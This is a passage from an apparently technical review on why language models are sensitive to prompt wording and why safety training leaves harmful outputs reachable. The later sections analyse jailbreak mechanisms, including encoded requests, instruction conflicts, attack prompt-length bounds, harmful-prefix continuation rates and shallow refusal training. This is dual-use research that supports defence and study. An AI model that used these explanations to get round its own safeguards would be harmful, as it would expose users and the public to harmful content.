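The first part of the variance is large when some questions are consistently harder than others. The second part comes from questions that a model gets right in some versions and wrong in others. A question it gets right in every version adds nothing, and one it gets right in half of them adds the maximum of 0.25 before averaging. The second part made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only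 once and could not separate that effect from random variation between runs.

The enormous swings were therefore partly an artefact, but changes on single questions are real and still need an explanation.

### Why training rewards a superficial cue

The most common explanation is shortcut learning. Training minimises average error on the training data, and relying on a cue that usually predicts the right answer lowers that error, even if the cue is unrelated to the task.

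Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 customer messages, half of them urgent and half routine. In 95% of the messages, the presence of an exclamation mark correctly indicates urgency or its absence correctly indicates routine. The model can also judge messages by their content with 90% accuracy, and the errors of the two methods are unrelated. In training, the model would make 50 errors if it judged by exclamation marks and 100 if it judged by content. The company then starts serving customers who use exclamation marks at random, so the marks match the right label only 50% of the time. On 1,000 new messages, the model would make 500 errors judging by exclamation marks, but still 100 judging by content.

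One might expect a good model to combine the two signals and come out ahead. It does combine them, but this doesn't help. The best weight for each signal on the training data is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{urgent})}{P(\text{routine})}=\pm\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\pm\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}\approx\pm2.94\pm2.20$$

Each sign is plus if that signal points to urgency and minus if it doesn't. Since 2.94 is greater than 2.20, the model follows the exclamation mark whenever the two signals conflict, so its decisions are the same as if it used the exclamation mark alone. It is right 95% of the time in training but only 50% of the time on the new messages, even though its other signal would have been right 90% of the time. Adding or deleting one exclamation mark reverses its decision on any message.

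If the model's reading of the content becomes more than 95% accurate, the content gets the larger weight and the shortcut no longer determines the answer. The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to wording, as this would suggest. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that sensitivity declined with size within model families. However, Romanou and colleagues found that changes to the prompt accounted for a large share of the variance in both small and large open models, and Kumar and Mishra report that larger models are not consistently more robust. The shortcut also slows the model's improvement at reading the content. Under the usual training loss, each example pushes the model towards a reliable new signal in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. Before the model has learned anything,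 that probability is 0.5, so 1,000 messages give a total push of 500 towards a perfectly reliable signal. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the total is only $950\times0.05+50\times0.95=95$. The model can still learn the better rule, but the push towards it is about a fifth as strong.

Kumar and Mishra list several real cues of this kind. A model may learn that the answer to a reading question usually comes at a certain place in the passage, or that a certain style goes with a certain label. They also describe a model doing arithmetic with memorised rules of thumb instead of a general method.

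A model can be confident in an error caused by a shortcut. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of spurious associations in training text and found that they lead to confident, consistent errors that persist as models get larger. Asking the model again would not expose such an error, because it would give the same wrong answer. The persistence also casts doubt on the hope, from the arithmetic above, that larger models will drop shortcuts. A larger model drops a shortcut only if it improves at the real task by more than the shortcut helps, and for an obscure fact that the training text seldom states, it may have no better signal to learn.

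### Frequent text, sentence structure and sensitive functions

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed a different source of error in *Embers of Autoregression*. A model that learned to predict text should be pulled towards common text, even when the task has one definite answer. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was probable and 13% of the time when it was improbable, although the decoding procedure was the same.

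Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. The probability of an answer given the prompt is proportional to how well the answer fits the prompt multiplied by how common the answer is in general. For example, changing one detail of a famous riddle can make the textbook answer wrong. If the new detail favours the correct answer by 100 to 1, but the textbook answer is 1,000 times as common in the training text, the textbook answer is still 10 times as probable. Kelly and colleagues found errors that fit this description. In about 8% of the wrong answers on their test, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of using the changed detail.

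*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib et al., 2025) examines a form of shortcut learning in which the cue is grammatical structure. If many geography questions in the training data share one sequence of parts of speech, a model can come to treat that sequence as a sign of geography. It may then name a country in reply to a nonsensical sentence with the same structure, and do worse on a sensible question with a different structure. Shaib and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by training models on synthetic data, and also found signs of it in GPT-4o. Other researchers can test for this specific cue.

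A third approach starts from the network's design. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, studied functions of strings of bits. (Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all large language models.) The average sensitivity of a function $f$ is the number of positions at which flipping a single bit would change the output, averaged over all inputs:

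$$\mathrm{as}(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\#\{i: f(x)\neq f(x^{(i)})\}\Big]$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For strings of 21 bits, copying the first bit has a sensitivity of 1, and taking the majority of the bits has a sensitivity of about 3.7. Parity, which asks whether the number of ones is odd, has a sensitivity of 21 because every flip changes the answer. Hahn and Rofin proved that transformers computing very sensitive functions sit at isolated points in the space of possible weights. A slight change in the weights stops such a transformer from computing its function, so training tends to end up at less sensitive functions.

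A preference for insensitive functions may help explain sensitivity to wording. A rule that follows a single cue is about as insensitive as a function can be, since changes anywhere else in the input don't affect its output. The theory may therefore supply part of what Kumar and Mishra said was missing, a reason why training would favor a shortcut when a more general rule also fits the data. However, it doesn't predict which shortcut, and it deals with inputs made of bits, which are very different from English.

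More than one of these accounts could be right, but they make different predictions about particular edits. Suppose a model answers a geography question correctly, and a tester replaces the question's words with nonsense of the same grammatical form. Shaib and colleagues' account predicts that the model may still give the old answer, while McCoy and colleagues' account predicts more errors because the new sentence is very improbable. If the tester instead keeps the wording but picks a place for which the right answer is obscure, McCoy and colleagues' account still predicts more errors, but Shaib and colleagues' doesn't. Hahn and Rofin's theory predicts difficulty wherever the answer depends on many parts of the input at once, however common the words are. The errors it predicts are typically answers that stay the same when they should change, so it doesn't explain well why typos change answers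 that should stay the same.

Existing results suggest that failing to keep track of many details and being thrown off by a typo have different causes. Hahn and Rofin's theory implies that working step by step should help with sensitive tasks. To find the parity of a long string, for example, a model can keep a running total, so each step depends on only two bits. In *Humanity's First Exam*, more reasoning raised the strict score of Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. When Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, missing small words and extra spaces, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss of accuracy only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The comparison is limited because these results come from different models and different tests.

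The frequency account does not easily explain the effects of formatting. If models did best with formats that are common on the web, models trained on similar web text should do well with the same formats, but Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models. Given the doubts about their scoring, someone should repeat this comparison with current models and better scoring before we give it much weight. However, Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to fail on the same variants, which suggests a shared cause in either the data or the design of the networks.

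### Learning what stays the same

Both surveys that describe the shortcut problem suggest causal and invariant learning as a remedy. This means training a model to rely only on relations that hold under all conditions. Kumar and Mishra put it first among their research directions, and Zhang and colleagues expect causal invariant learning to become a major topic within five years. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that features that cause the right answer still predict it when someone intervenes and changes other things, while shortcuts may not. For example, a burst pipe makes a customer's message urgent regardless of its punctuation.

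Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned the idea into a training objective in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It requires data from several environments, such as different hospitals or websites:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every }e$$

$\Phi$ turns an input into features, $w$ makes a prediction from them, and $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The constraint requires the same $w$ to be the best choice in every environment.

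Suppose the customer messages came from two offices of equal size, and the exclamation mark agreed with the label 97% of the time in one and 93% in the other. The average is still 95%, so ordinary training still uses the cue. But the best weight for the exclamation mark is $\ln(97/3)\approx3.48$ in the first office and $\ln(93/7)\approx2.59$ in the second. No single weight is best in both, so the constraint rules out the cue. The best weight for the content is 2.20 in both offices, so the model can still use the content. It now gets 90% right in training, worse than before, and 90% right on the new messages, much better than before.

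Arjovsky and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label in training but mostly predicted the wrong label in the test. Test accuracy was about 17% with ordinary training and about 67% with their method.

If both offices had shown exactly 95% agreement, nothing in the data would have distinguished the cue from the content. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed this limitation. In a simple linear setting, the method is guaranteed to work only if there are more environments than dimensions of spurious features. With fewer environments, it can select a predictor that uses the shortcuts. In non-linear settings, it can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data, although it is meant largely for test data that differ. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz,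 2020) compared many such methods on image benchmarks and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of them.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) separates two reasons for failure. There may be too little data, or too little variety in it, to reveal what is invariant, or the data may be sufficient but no efficient algorithm can find the invariant. In the first case, more varied environments would help but better algorithms would not. The proofs of computational hardness rest on assumptions and concern specially constructed worst cases, and the paper stresses that many practical problems are easier.

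Environments are hard to define for a language model. Web text doesn't come sorted into sources that differ only in their shortcuts, and the number of possible cues is enormous, which makes Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition hard to meet. *GRIT* (2025) instead uses pairs of inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter, which are easier to collect. It estimates from these differences which directions in the model's features to ignore, then trains a classifier that does not respond to them. The paper also shows when a limited number of imperfect pairs is enough. A question and its paraphrase would be a natural pair, but GRIT trains only a classifier on top of fixed features, which is a much smaller task than training a language model.

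Even if a method that looks for stable regularities worked at full scale, it would probably leave some of these failures in place. It could discard exclamation marks as a sign of urgency, because they predict urgency better in some offices than in others. But common sentences are more probable than rare ones in almost any collection of text. If McCoy and colleagues are right about the altered riddles, this regularity is why models tend to give the familiar answer, and the method would probably not remove it.

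## Why does safety training leave some harmful behaviour reachable?

Developers apply safety training to a base model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, including some about the things they want the model to refuse. Most theories of jailbreaks hold that safety training makes harmful answers rare but does not remove them, so the right input can still produce them. The theories differ on why this happens and how much of it can be proved.

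### Conflicting aims and uneven coverage

The best-known account is informal. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

The first reason is *competing objectives*. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can word a request so that a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text so far. The training to follow instructions or predict text then works against the training to refuse.

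The second reason is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in an unusual form, such as an encoding, without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods, mostly built on these two ideas, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were leading models in early 2023 but are now obsolete. On each model, at least one method worked for every one of 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own testing. They then tried only the three strongest methods on another 317 requests, and at least one of the three worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

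The controlled comparisons are better evidence for the explanation than high success rates alone, since an attack can work for reasons its designer didn't think of. One attack that created a conflict between instructions and refusal worked on 25% of the requests to GPT-4, but when Wei and colleagues reversed its instructions, it worked on none. Encoded requests mostly confused the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose replies were unclear 91% of the time. GPT-4 was less safe here because it could read the requests, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of them.

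Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train models to do, and every new ability lets a model understand a form of request that safety training may not have covered. Wei and colleagues also argued that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Almost any successful jailbreak fits one of the two categories after the fact, which weakens this account. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the training data, so they could only confirm their hypotheses indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and described the reasons for specific failures as insufficiently understood.

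### The model as a mixture

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) presents a theorem within a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. The framework scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for a given behaviour, such as politeness. A model's expected score after a prompt is the average score of the sentence it produces next.

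They then write the probability that the model gives to a whole text as a mixture:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

$P_-$ is an ill-behaved part, $P_+$ is a well-behaved part, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model reads any prompt. The motivation for this split is that training text comes from many sources, which can be sorted into polite and impolite groups.

The theorem needs two conditions. The expected score of $P_-$ must be at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. The two parts must also remain *distinguishable*, which means that in text drawn from $P_-$, each new sentence $s_{n+1}$ is on average more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ by a fixed margin:

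$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P_-(s_{n+1}\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}{P_+(s_{n+1}\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}\right]>\beta\quad\text{for every }n$$

The left side is a KL divergence. Under these conditions, for any $\epsilon>0$, there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

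The proof rests on Bayes' rule. A prompt $s$ is evidence about which part the text comes from, and it changes the odds between them:

$$\frac{\text{weight of }P_-}{\text{weight of }P_+}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.000001 and each sentence of the prompt adds 2 to the log-likelihood ratio on average. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Since $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)\approx13.8$, the two parts reach even odds after about 7 sentences:

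| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 55% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

The model's behaviour seems to barely change for most of the attacker's prompt, then changes within a few sentences. The prompt length required depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, so better safety training that made $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller would force the attacker to add only three or four sentences. Doubling $\beta$ would halve the required length.

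Other common precautions also make the attacker's prompt longer but don't rule out an attack. If the developer starts every conversation with a text asking for good behaviour, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that text. If the system generates 100 replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs $\ln(100)/\beta$ more sentences, or 2.3 in the example. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for $P_+$, so the attacker has to outweigh them as well.

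Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training might even raise $\beta$. They estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger for Llama 2 13B chat, which was trained on human preferences, than for its base model. If training cut $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.000001 and raised $\beta$ from 0.4 to 2, the ill-behaved part would become ten thousand times rarer by default, but the prompt needed to bring it to even odds would shrink from about 12 sentences to 7.

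Their measurements rely on a stand-in for $P_-$, a limitation they acknowledge. Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of the chat model to show an undesirable trait and used that copy instead. The traits, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, were mild. For disagreeableness, the fitted values predicted that the chat model's behaviour would change after about three sentences, and it did change after roughly that many. The arithmetic can therefore describe a real model, at least when a little fine-tuning can produce the trait.

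### Harmful answers that stay in range

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Mission Impossible*. They split a prompt into a *concept*, the information it asks for, and a *query*, the wording around it. An attacker may change only the query, which is roughly like requiring an altered picture to still show the same thing. They also assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query affects only how probable each one is.

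Their first result concerns pretraining. Let $h$ be the share of prompts in the training data that have a harmful concept, and $\hat R$ the model's average error on the training prompts. The error on a prompt is the total variation distance between the model's answers and the true distribution of answers, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

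$$\text{expected error on harmful prompts}\le\frac{1}{h}\left(\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training prompts, and $\pi$ and $\rho$ are probability distributions over possible models before and after pretraining. This is a PAC-Bayesian bound, a standard guarantee of how well average performance on training data carries over to new data. The square root term allows for worse performance on new data, and dividing by $h$ covers the case where all the error falls on the harmful prompts.

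If 1% of the prompts are harmful and the quantity in brackets is 0.002, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.2, so the model imitates harmful answers quite accurately. If the quantity in brackets is 0.02, the bound is 2, which is useless because the error never exceeds 1. The bound is therefore useful only when the model's overall error is small compared with the share of harmful prompts. Its conclusion, that a model which imitates harmful text well will produce harmful text, is hardly surprising for a base model.

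The second result, about what happens after safety training, depends on a strong assumption. Su and colleagues assume that safety training makes harmful answers learned in pretraining less probable but doesn't eliminate them. They cite experiments in which other researchers got harmful answers from safety-trained models by making direct requests and changing only how the program picks the next token.

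They also point to the usual objective of training on human preferences. It rewards good answers but subtracts a penalty, $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from an earlier version of the model $p_0$, to keep the model from drifting into useless replies. (This penalty also limits how much reward the training can gain.) The ideal solution has a known form:

$$p^*(\text{answer})\propto p_0(\text{answer})\,e^{\,r/\lambda}$$

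where $r$ is the reward for the answer. The exponential is never zero, so an answer that was possible before remains possible. For example, suppose the earlier model gave a harmful answer 20% of the time and refused 80% of the time, and the harmful answer's reward is lower by $10\lambda$. After training, the harmful answer has a probability of about 1 in 90,000.

To get from there to jailbreaks, Su and colleagues treat the probabilities of all $n$ possible answers to a concept as a single point in a space. (In this formula, $n$ counts answers, not training prompts.) A region of that space, the harmful zone, contains the points at which harmful answers have a total probability of at least some small threshold. They assume that an attacker can move the point towards the harmful zone by a distance of up to $\epsilon$ by changing the query. The probability that a jailbreak exists is then at least

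$$1-\kappa\left(1-\Phi\big(a+\epsilon\sqrt{n-1}\big)\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ rises with the proportion of possible answers that are harmful. $\kappa$ measures how concentrated the trained models are in the safest part of the space, compared with an even spread.

Their theorem is headed "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but the strength of its guarantee depends heavily on $\kappa$. With $n=1{,}001$, $a=0$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, $\Phi$ is about 0.943. If the models are spread evenly, $\kappa$ is 1 and the probability of a jailbreak is at least 94%. With $\kappa=10$ it is at least 43%, and with $\kappa=20$ the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. If training confined the models to a safe region with a millionth of the total volume, $\kappa$ would be at least a million. Safety training is meant to concentrate models in a safe region, so the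 theorem covers weak safety training much better than strong safety training.

Su and colleagues tested part of their diagnosis by changing the penalty. For harmful training requests, they put a safety reminder before the request in the earlier model's input, so that the penalty favoured safer answers in the new model. As predicted, the average attack success rate fell, from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. But most attacks that worked before still worked. Either the penalty isn't the main reason harmful answers survive, or the earlier model could still produce many of them despite the reminder.

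### Does a trained network behave like a fixed mixture?

Any distribution over texts can be split into two parts in countless ways, so Wolf and colleagues' equation for $P$ assumes very little by itself. The argument depends mainly on the two conditions, and both are hard to satisfy.

The theorem requires $P_-$ to behave badly after every prompt, but a model might give harmful answers to some odd inputs without containing a part that behaves badly so consistently. If such a part does exist and has some weight, it is a small step to conclude that some prompt will bring it out, so the theorem's main contribution is the length of that prompt.

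The margin $\beta$ also has to hold at every prompt length. Suppose the first sentence adds 2 to the log-likelihood ratio, the next adds 1, the next 0.5, and so on. The total never exceeds 4, but the attacker in the example needs 13.8, so the ill-behaved part never gets more than 0.006% of the weight. Wolf and colleagues can relax the condition to allow a margin that shrinks slowly, as a power of the prompt's length, but not one that shrinks this fast.

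Some experiments suggest that prompts act roughly like evidence for choosing between fixed alternatives. A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived the curve that a Bayesian learner would follow as the number of examples grows. They trained small models on synthetic text from five random processes, fitted the curve to the first 5% of the data points and predicted the rest. The typical error was 4.9% of the average value, compared with 6.2% for the best competing formula. When they fitted all the data, the four formulas did about equally well.

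In these small models, light fine-tuning changed the weights of the five processes but not what the model had learned about each. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples in the prompt stopped bringing back the unwanted processes. Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The later training lowered the initial probability of harmful behaviour, but the tuned model picked it up from examples as readily as the base model did. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, $\alpha$ fell and $\beta$ stayed about the same. This supports the general picture but not the conjecture that safety training raises $\beta$.

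The synthetic experiments favour the theory a little, since the training text really was a mixture. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested existing models and got a different answer. They used data whose order doesn't matter, such as the results of patients in a drug trial. A Bayesian learner that has seen 50 patients should predict the same for patient 51 as for patient 100:

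$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$$

Under the martingale property, a model's average prediction for patient 100 should stay the same if it first generates imaginary patients 51 to 99, because generating them gives the model no new information. Individual predictions may still vary from run to run. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this property in some settings. It tended to hold when the models generated short sequences, but their predictions drifted over longer ones.

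Those models are old, but the finding counts against the strictest version of the mixture theory, in which every example is an independent draw from one fixed process. It doesn't refute Wolf and colleagues' version, in which each of the two parts may depend on the order of sentences in any way. The mixture is probably best treated as an approximation that predicts fairly well how behaviour changes as a prompt grows, rather than a description of what the network computes. The drift is also a reason to be careful with predictions about very long prompts.

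### What a proof of existence leaves out

If $\alpha$ is exactly zero, the formula gives an infinite prompt length and the theorem no longer applies. If $\alpha$ is merely very small, the required prompt can still be short enough to use. At a gain of 2 per sentence, even $\alpha=10^{-1000}$ would require only about 1,150 sentences, which would fit in many current models' context windows, though the gain probably would not stay that high over so many sentences.

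The theorem is also about the length of a prompt, not the effort of finding it. Seven sentences contain about 100 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are more than $10^{500}$ texts of that length, so blind search is hopeless. The proof avoids this search by drawing the prompt from $P_-$, where most sufficiently long texts will work. A real attacker doesn't have $P_-$, but Wolf and colleagues' stand-in for it shows that an approximation can be enough. Su and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker can find a suitable query, without estimating how many attempts that would take.

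A jailbreak that certainly exists but takes a billion attempts to find is a smaller practical problem for defenders than one an amateur can find in an afternoon. Wei and colleagues' results show that jailbreaks were easy to find in 2023, but neither theorem explains why. Other work attributes this partly to safety training that acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer.

### Removing the material before training

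If harmful answers survive safety training because the model learned the underlying material in pretraining, a model that never saw that material should be much harder to push into producing them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The material they studied was biology knowledge that researchers use as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

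Their strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of technical words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version passed such documents to a small classifier and removed only those it flagged. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models with the milder filter throughout and others with it only in the last phase, after strong filtering. Even using it throughout added less than 1% to the computing cost. To measure knowledge and not test-taking skill, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model scored each possible answer separately without seeing the others. Guessing gives about 25% on both (all figures in per cent):

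| Training data | Target knowledge, multiple choice | Target knowledge, answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Strong filter, then milder filter in the last phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models fell to about chance on the second test and lost little or no general ability. They stayed above chance on multiple-choice questions, possibly because they had learned general tricks for answering them.

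O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary encyclopaedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on the target questions didn't change. This is good evidence for the assumption that Su and colleagues needed, since a safeguard that training on unrelated text can undo can't have removed the knowledge.

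A smaller but more detailed test used medicine as the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. For the largest model, removing tokens set back its learning of medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing documents. Both factors grew with model size.

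A factor of 7,000 is finite, so even this filter didn't bring the equivalent of $\alpha$ to zero. The filtered models could still produce medical words, but they nearly always used them wrongly.

A model can learn to refuse requests about a subject it doesn't know. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model trained without medical tokens refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. They suggest that it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. However, the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

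A model trained on filtered data may have almost none of the harmful knowledge, but it can still use that knowledge when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and placed a passage containing the answer before each one, as a search tool might. The filtered models did well on these questions. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection overall, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

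These experiments also test jailbreak theories only indirectly. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no instruction tuning and no training to refuse, so there was no refusal for a jailbreak to defeat. The results show that removing knowledge at the source works better than suppressing it later, but Wolf and colleagues' $P_-$ is a way of behaving, such as rudeness or a readiness to comply, rather than a set of facts.

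Filtering seems to work much less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on data with less toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. They suggest that a filter can catch most precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from text that looks harmless. Readiness to comply with requests would be even harder to filter out, since it is most of what makes a chatbot useful.

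## Why does safety training mostly change the first words of an answer?

Chatbots tend to refuse in stock phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Google's Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Much of what safety training changed in the two models was these opening words. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*, and it helps explain why jailbreaks have been so easy to find.

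### Measuring the change token by token

To locate the change, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each instruction. They gave the instruction $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of that answer to a safety-trained model and to its base model, then compared the two models' probabilities for token $k$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

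Suppose only two words are possible at each position, and at the first position the trained model gives the refusing one a probability of 0.98 while the base model gives it 0.05. The KL divergence is then about 2.8. At a later position where the two models' probabilities for a word are 0.60 and 0.55, it is only about 0.005. The real models showed a similar pattern, with a much higher KL divergence in the first few tokens than in later ones. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found that the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, so safety training also changes later positions, but much less.

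The opening words also strongly affect whether the rest of an answer is harmful. When Qi and colleagues made the base version of Llama-2-7B start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, and a base model learns this from ordinary documents. A harmful opening has the opposite effect on a safety-trained model. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when its reply started with 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it started with 40.

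Safety training can make a harmful answer rare by changing only the probability of its first token. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so making the first token a thousand times less likely makes the whole answer a thousand times less likely, even if every later probability stays the same.

Qi and colleagues point out that nothing in ordinary training pushes the change beyond the first words. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer. When developers train a model by scoring its own replies, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets no penalty for what it would have written next. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such results come from selected models and do not show that later training changes only style.

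Example refusals can run to hundreds of tokens, and safety training covers every token. Why do the later ones have so little effect?

### Why a confident prediction leaves little to learn

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the tendency of language models to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. They call this *autoregressive consistency*. A base model has it on a set of harmful requests $x$ and answers $y$ if, for every $\epsilon>0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

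$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_t)>1-\epsilon\quad\text{for all }t>t_c$$

After enough tokens of either a refusal or a harmful reply, the base model assigns nearly all of its probability to one next token.

A network first computes a score for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each probability changes when each score changes slightly. With two possible tokens, of probability $p$ and $1-p$, it is

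$$A=p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is $2p(1-p)$. Under the usual training loss, an example containing the first token also pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$:

| Probability of the refusal token | Size of the Jacobian | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At 0.99 the probabilities hardly respond to the scores, and the training example hardly moves the scores.

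For a full vocabulary, Lyu and colleagues prove that the Jacobian's size is below $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ at every position after $t_c$. The gradient of the probabilities with respect to the weights is the Jacobian multiplied by the scores' response to the weights, so it is below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ if that response is at most $C$. One step of training therefore barely changes the later predictions, which remain confident, so the next step barely changes them either. The same argument applies to each further step, so the trained model differs from its base model mainly at the start of an answer. The proof covers supervised training on refusals and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

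The theorem also assumes that the network's output changes smoothly with its weights, that the weights move only a limited distance in total, and that training succeeds on the first few tokens.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the model is nearly certain of the next token. Lyu and colleagues measured the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but then levelled off nearer to 0.5 than to 1. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the bound on the Jacobian is 1, which is too loose to rule anything out. In the two-token example, the Jacobian is largest at a probability of 0.5.

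Lyu and colleagues accept that this supports only a "soft" version of their assumption. They argue that 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, since many wordings mean the same thing. That is true, but the theorem is about exact tokens, and a model that is certain to refuse can still spread its probability over many wordings of the refusal.

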